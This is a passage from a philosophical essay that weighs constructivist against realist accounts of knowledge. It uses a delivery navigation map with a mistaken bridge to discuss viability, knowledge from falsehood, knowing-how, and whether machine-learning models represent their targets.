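Von Glasersfeld started from the sceptics' arguments rather than from claims about the brain, so his version avoids the contradiction by accepting the third premise. If realism serves someone's purposes well, they can decline his proposal without making a mistake.

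### Whether success and failure are plain facts

1. To call a model viable is to say that someone relied on it and reached her goal.
2. People can be wrong about whether they have reached a goal.
3. To say that an obstacle defeated a model is to say that something other than the model got in the way.
4. So constructivists already describe facts that don't depend on anyone's beliefs.

A constructivist can reinterpret each premise in terms of experience. The office manager who thinks the bin is full of cans learns she was wrong when she empties it and sees paper, so a later experience takes precedence over an earlier one. On this reading, an obstacle is whatever she experiences when things don't go as she expected.

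The Austrian philosopher Josef Mitterer, who criticises both realists and constructivists, offers a bolder reply. Suppose someone says a table is plastic, then runs her hand over it, gets a splinter and says it is wood. Mitterer argues that her second description, not the table, is her basis for rejecting the first. She now presupposes the second description, and she can't refer to the table itself without describing it again.

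Gadenne thinks this gets the order wrong. She got the splinter first and changed her description because of it. She could also have pointed at the table without describing it. He seems to be right about the order, but von Glasersfeld could agree with him, because getting a splinter is an experience.

Memory causes the constructivist more trouble. "This route has worked a hundred times" is a claim about a hundred past experiences, which we now know only through memories and records. Gadenne remarks that we can never be sure we remember our experiences correctly. If uncertainty is a reason to stop making claims about the world, it is also a reason to stop claiming that anything has been viable.

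Boghossian argues that if facts hold only relative to a theory, a regress follows, and constructivism may face a similar one. Suppose the claim "the route worked" is only viable. Calling it viable means that relying on it has worked, which is another claim about success. If that claim is also only viable, the series never ends. A constructivist can stop the regress by accepting, as a plain fact, that someone had certain experiences. She is then a realist about experience, though not yet about anything beyond it.

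Gadenne argues that the world must have some structure of its own. Constructivists generally accept that something independent of our minds resists us, but they deny that it is divided into objects and facts before anyone applies concepts to it. Gadenne replies that if it were completely uniform, it couldn't explain why we can walk through an open door but not through the wall beside it, a difference that no amount of thinking changes. All the variety in our experience would then have to come from our own minds, which is idealism, and we would need some mysterious link between minds to explain why other people bump into the same walls.

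This argument doesn't show what doors and walls are like in themselves, and Gadenne doesn't claim it does. He allows that red and green may not exist outside our minds. But if constructivists explain failure by constraints outside our control, as von Glasersfeld and Cobb did, they have to accept that the constraints differ from place to place, which is a modest form of structural realism.

### Where a model came from and whether it is right

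1. People build all their knowledge out of their own experience.
2. Someone can build a thing that matches something else, as a surveyor does when she draws an accurate map.
3. So the fact that people build their knowledge doesn't show that it fails to match the world.

Gadenne separates two theses that constructivists usually present as one. The first, an empirical finding, is that cognition is a constructive process. Psychologists have shown, for instance, that expectations affect what people see and remember. The second, a philosophical claim, is that people can't know a world that exists and has a structure independently of their minds. The second doesn't follow from the first. A thought about an apple may be right even if the chain of causes between them is long and complicated. McCarthy and Sears likewise argue that people make beliefs but have to discover whether they are true.

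Philosophers accused theories like von Glasersfeld's of the "genetic fallacy", the mistake of judging a claim by its origin. He answered that these philosophers think of knowledge as a timeless commodity that exists before anyone discovers it, but few realists need to think that. They can agree that nobody knew about Neptune until astronomers built up that knowledge from observations and calculations, and hold only that the planet was already there.

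He also argued that nobody can compare a model with reality apart from experience. But that argument doesn't depend on knowledge being constructed. If an angel dictated a complete physics textbook to you, you still couldn't compare it with reality apart from experience. So the claim that people build their knowledge adds nothing to his case against realism.

A better reply is that the builder supplies part of the content. Von Glasersfeld pointed out that nobody can measure anything without a unit, and that people create units. Someone had to invent the centimetre before anyone could measure a table as 180 centimetres long and 90 wide. But the table is twice as long as it is wide whether you measure it in centimetres or inches, because that ratio depends on the table and not on the unit.

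Gadenne says something similar about concepts. People might have had no interest in distinguishing meadows from forests, and a language could exist without the distinction. But nobody could learn or apply the words "meadow" and "forest" if there were no differences between the two. Language affects which features people attend to, but it can't create those features.

This objection succeeds, but it doesn't prove realism, because a model's origin doesn't show that the model matches anything either. For example, the taxi networks learned by the same general method, but one ended up with a much better map than another.

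### What other people's agreement is worth

1. Each person's knowledge concerns only her own experience.
2. So other people, as she knows them, are models that she has built.
3. When a friend agrees with her, one of her models agrees with another.
4. So agreement gives her no independent evidence, and a correction can't show that she was wrong about anything outside her experience.

Von Glasersfeld accepted the first two premises. He described the world we live in, "including other persons", as a collection of conjectural models. He didn't think this made agreement worthless, because a model of a friend can fail. The friend in the snow, for instance, might have turned up late by the shorter road. He thought corroboration was the only objectivity available, so he regarded considering others as an epistemological requirement, not an ethical assumption.

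Von Glasersfeld used an example, quoted by Riegler, to explain how people correct their concepts. Suppose nobody has told you that a mermaid has a tail instead of legs, and you imagine a woman with both. You can follow any number of stories about mermaids without trouble. You will correct your idea only if it conflicts with a picture or with something other people say. Until then your concept fits, since for him finding a fit means only that you have noticed no discrepancy.

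This describes well how people discover misunderstandings. But when you see the picture, you conclude that you had misunderstood the stories all along, not that your idea has just become wrong, because the storytellers meant a creature without legs. That conclusion is about what other people had in mind while everything you noticed still fitted your idea.

The value of agreement also depends on facts about other people. Suppose you and a friend are each right 90% of the time about whether a distant light is on. If "on" and "off" are equally likely and you both say "on" after looking separately, the chance that you are right rises to about 99%. If your friend only repeated what you said, the chance stays at 90%, even though hearing him say "on" may be the same experience for you in both cases.

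A constructivist can look for further experiences that distinguish the two, for example by asking him what colour the light was. But she can't explain why the answer matters without assuming that he has eyes of his own and that something reaches both his eyes and hers. Von Glasersfeld preferred to call shared results "intersubjective" instead of "objective", to avoid making claims about the world. Yet a result can be intersubjective only if there is more than one subject, which is a claim about what exists beyond any one person's experience.

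Constructivists sometimes reply that realists use the word "true" to silence people. Riegler says that truth has only a rhetorical function, such as making a speaker's view unassailable, and von Glasersfeld expected his theory to make people more tolerant. Gadenne answers that for a realist, "A is true" is exactly as well justified as A. An engineer who disagrees with a colleague about a bridge needs measurements to persuade him, because adding that her view corresponds to reality gives him no new reason to accept it.

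Von Glasersfeld never denied that other people exist, so he could treat their existence as a useful assumption. He could then explain what it is like to be corroborated or corrected, but not why one person should trust another's observations.

### A bridge that the van never crosses

None of these objections settles whether a viable but false model counts as knowledge. Suppose a delivery firm's navigation system sends its van from the depot to a bakery by the ring road, which takes 9 minutes. The system's map also shows a 14-minute route over a road bridge, but the bridge is actually a footbridge across the river. The van always takes the ring road because it is quicker, so no delivery has exposed the error.

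Knowledge is usually taken to be factive, meaning that only truths can be known. On this view, nobody can know that vans can cross the bridge, because it is a footbridge. Ordinary speech supports this, since it sounds contradictory to say "The dispatcher knows that vans can cross, but they can't." If she finds out about the footbridge, she will say that she thought she knew the way over the river, not that she used to know it. But factivity applies to individual claims, and a map contains thousands. The dispatcher can know where the ring road goes while being wrong about the bridge, so the question of whether a false model is knowledge has no single answer.

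One can reject factivity without being a constructivist. *Epistemic Fallibilism* proposes to drop truth from the definition of knowledge and count any well-justified belief as knowledge. Investigators have only evidence, and even very strong evidence sometimes supports a falsehood. In philosophers' stories about people who are justified but mistaken, only an all-knowing narrator can reveal the mistake. By this definition, if the firm bought its map from a careful surveyor, the dispatcher would know that vans can cross the river.

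This proposal is still stricter than viability, which requires only that the deliveries arrive. If the mapmaker had guessed about the bridge, the deliveries would still arrive, but the dispatcher's belief would have no good justification. Its drawback is that we would have to say the dispatcher knew that vans could cross the bridge and later discovered that they couldn't.

### Knowing how to get there

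The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. You can know how to ride a bicycle without being able to say how you stay upright, and your ability is neither true nor false. Von Glasersfeld says that to know is to possess ways of acting and thinking that let people reach their goals, which is quite a good definition of knowing how. A realist can accept it as a definition of knowing how but deny that it covers knowing that something is so.

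On this reading, the system knows how to get a van to the bakery, or at least has the ability we call knowing how in people. Its error about the bridge doesn't detract from this ability as long as the ring road is open. If the ring road floods, the system will send the van to the footbridge, so it doesn't know how to reach the bakery in a flood. Knowing how also depends on the world, because the directions have to lead to the bakery and not merely seem to.

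Riegler rejects a sharp division between the two kinds of knowledge and treats them as the ends of a continuum. He sketches a model that a computer could run. Its smallest parts are expectations, each of which is a bell curve that scores an incoming signal. A concept adds the scores up and applies if the total reaches a threshold $\theta$:

$$\sum_{i} h_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right) \ge \theta.$$

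Here $x_i$ is a signal, $\mu_i$ is its expected value, $h_i$ is how much the expectation matters, and $\sigma_i$ is how much deviation is allowed. Suppose the expected values for "apple" are green, round and about 7 centimetres across, each expectation can score up to 1, and the threshold is 1.5. A red apple scores about 2, so it still counts as an apple. A green tennis ball scores nearly 3, so it also counts until a bite provides evidence against it.

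A schema links a concept to a sequence of actions, such as walking to the apple and grasping it. The sequence also includes expectations that act as checkpoints. If one fails, the system switches to another schema. People learn to ride a bicycle by adding checkpoints to a crude instruction such as "push the pedals". Similarly, a chemist learns to recognise sodium by starting with a crude test, such as whether it has a silvery sheen, and adding others.

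In Riegler's theory, all of this is knowledge, and usefulness replaces both truth and justification. Knowledge is usually defined as a special kind of belief, but Riegler defines a belief as a conscious reflection on knowledge one already has. In his view, a kingfisher that allows for the bending of light when it dives for a fish has knowledge but no beliefs, and he would presumably say the same of a navigation system. This is an advantage of his theory, because the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief excludes anything without beliefs, however skilled.

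The bridge is a harder case for Riegler. The van passes all its checkpoints on every trip to the bakery, so the ring road is part of what the system knows. The bridge is like the mermaid's legs in that nothing the system has met conflicts with it, so Riegler could say that it counts as knowledge for now. But he also says that knowledge is viable when it supports the subject's survival, and the bridge has never helped the system do anything. A careful constructivist could therefore call the bridge untested and deny that it is knowledge until a van has used it.

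That is sensible advice for the dispatcher, who might send someone to look at the river before the next flood. But the map also correctly places hundreds of streets that the van has never used, and Riegler's account has to treat them the same way as the bridge. From her desk, the dispatcher can't tell them apart either, whatever theory she holds, but a realist can say there is already a difference for her to discover.

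Knowing how may be harder to separate from truth than Riegler supposes. He takes up the philosopher Stephen Hetherington's proposal that knowing that something is so is the ability to reply, represent or reason "accurately" about it. A system that wrongly reports a road bridge when the dispatcher asks about ways over the river lacks that ability, even if no van ever tries to cross.

### True conclusions from false premises

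The system calculated that the ring road is the quickest route by comparing 9 minutes with 14. The 14-minute figure is false, because no van can get across. Can the dispatcher still know that the ring road is quickest?

Ted Warfield argued in "Knowledge from Falsehood" (2005) that people often gain knowledge by reasoning from a false belief. A speaker counts 53 people at his talk and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. He counted one person twice after she changed seats, and only 52 people are there. He still surely knows he has enough handouts.

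Peter Klein describes a man who believes that his secretary told him on Friday about an appointment on Monday. She told him on Thursday, but he still knows that he has the appointment. According to *Epistemically Useful Falsehoods*, Klein holds that a conclusion drawn from a falsehood is justified if the person's reasoning is close enough to a line of reasoning that contains only truths. He still seems to regard the falsehood as a defect, though not a fatal one.

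Others reply that these people's knowledge doesn't come from the false premise. The speaker's count also supports the claim that there are about 50 people in the room, which is true and is all he needs. *Knowledge Despite Falsehood* defends a reply of this kind, and compares such knowledge to your knowledge that the Amazon rainforest has more than 57 trees, which you have probably never inferred from anything.

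Not every true conclusion from a false premise is knowledge. Suppose you see a toy dog in a yard, mistake it for a real one and conclude that there is an animal in the yard. If a cat happens to be asleep behind the shed, you are right, but only by luck. Warfield used a case like this to argue that the reply fails because it would count such lucky conclusions as knowledge. Its defenders therefore have to say which nearby truths can support knowledge.

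The bridge passes any reasonable test of this kind. Suppose the streets on either side of the river account for 13 of the 14 minutes, and the map is right about those streets. Then the system's own data show that no bridge at that spot could make the route faster than the ring road, so the dispatcher knows that the ring road is quickest.

In a variant of this case, the map wrongly marks a canal road as closed, so the system never calculates how long that road takes. The canal road takes 12 minutes, and the ring road is still quickest. The system recommends the same route as before and the van arrives just as reliably, but the dispatcher is right by luck, because nothing in the system rules out that the canal road takes 6 minutes. The two cases are equally viable as long as the van keeps to the ring road, but on most accounts of knowledge they differ.

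In *Knowledge from Blindspots*, Borchert, Comesaña and Kearl argue that people can gain knowledge by reasoning from a blindspot, which is a claim that can't be true if the person believes it, such as "I have no beliefs". They argue that a false premise can sometimes be essential to such reasoning, so that no nearby truth could replace it.

Ordinary usage seems to support Warfield's view that knowledge can be inferred from a false premise. In *Knowledge From Falsehood*, Turri asked people about cases such as a fan who thinks an actress's green dress is blue and infers that it isn't red. People said the conclusion was knowledge, although they judged the premise false and not known.

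Azzouni (2024), in *Blur and Knowledge from Falsehood*, cites evidence from neural networks to support the claim that knowledge can come from falsehood. Image-recognition networks trained only on sharp pictures fail badly on blurred ones, and blurring the edges of the visual field improves recognition. But a blurred picture mostly leaves out detail, as the London Underground map does, so it is a less clear example of falsehood than a miscount.

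None of these examples shows that a falsehood can be known. There really are enough handouts, and the dress isn't red. So the examples don't support replacing truth with viability, but they explain how someone can gain a good deal of knowledge from a partly false model.

### Falsehoods that are true enough

The philosopher Catherine Elgin gives falsehoods a larger role in *True Enough* (2017), which is mainly about understanding rather than knowledge. Scientists explain how gases behave with the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as points that take up no room and don't attract each other. No such gas exists, but the law predicts the pressure of ordinary air to well within 1%. Elgin says such a falsehood can be a proper part of understanding if it is true enough, meaning that its departure from the truth doesn't matter for the purpose at hand. It also makes a feature that real gases share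 easier to see. The law isn't true enough for predictions at 500 times atmospheric pressure, where it is wrong by more than a fifth.

Rancourt (2014) also argues in *Better understanding through falsehood* that a person's understanding can increase while her beliefs become less accurate overall. For example, a student who learns the simple gas law before she knows its limits might pick up some false beliefs about molecules but become able to explain why a tyre's pressure rises on a hot day.

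Constructivists may welcome this view, because whether something is true enough depends on a purpose. But it doesn't justify including the bridge. The navigation system probably also treats roads as lines with no width. That is false of every road, but it is true enough for deliveries because it makes routes easier to calculate and barely affects the times. The bridge doesn't simplify anything or help anyone understand the town, and it is harmless on the bakery run only because it plays no part in that trip.

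### Whether a network represents anything

The map's errors have been clear so far because it has labels. Machine-learning models usually lack such labels, and they find patterns by calculations that look nothing like the processes they predict. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan considers the argument that such models therefore don't represent those processes at all and can't help anyone understand them.

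She compares them to toy models. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of counters on a board and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own kind. The board became segregated, even when each counter needed only a minority of its neighbours to match it. No city works like this, since the model leaves out the cost of moving house and institutional racism. But according to the philosopher James Nguyen, a model can represent a city without resembling it if a key translates facts about the model into true claims about the city. The key for Schelling's model turns "this board must become segregated" into "a city whose residents have such preferences is susceptible to segregation".

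A photographic negative looks less like its subject than an ordinary print does, but someone who has the key, the rule for inverting the colours, can learn the same things from it. Sullivan applies this idea to a network that detects skin cancer from pictures shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels. The network can still represent moles despite the distortion if there is a suitable key, though in practice nobody may know what it is. Readers who still think that representation requires resemblance can ask whether the network's idealisations have failed, which she considers a more useful question. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) similarly concludes that deep-learning models represent their targets but are highly idealised.

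Sullivan's view is still realist, even though it separates usefulness from resemblance and so may sound constructivist, because the key has to yield true claims about the target. In the navigation map's key, each line stands for a road that a van can use, so the map yields a true claim about the ring road and a false one about the bridge. Someone could correct the false claim by adding "except at the river" to the key, but only after finding the footbridge. If people may change the key to fit the answer, any map can represent any town, which is Newman's problem again.

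Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, objects that scientists who use general-purpose networks seldom have a key that assigns meanings to the network's parts. They read off the prediction, whereas Schelling reasoned from what his counters stood for. Kieval adds that probes and interventions mainly explain the network, and don't necessarily give people a representation they can use to reason about the world.

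He thinks designers can supply part of what is missing by building their knowledge of the subject into the network. The designers of AlphaFold2 did this with the distances between parts of a protein, which must obey the triangle inequality: the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. If a network respects such constraints, scientists have some reason to think it has captured real structure, even if they can't say what the network's parts mean.

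The delivery firm could apply this to a network that learns travel times from past trips. The quickest time from the depot to the bakery can't be longer than the quickest time from the depot to the school plus the quickest time from the school to the bakery. Building this rule into the network would exclude many impossible towns. It wouldn't exclude a town with a road bridge over the river, because the quickest times in that town also obey the rule.
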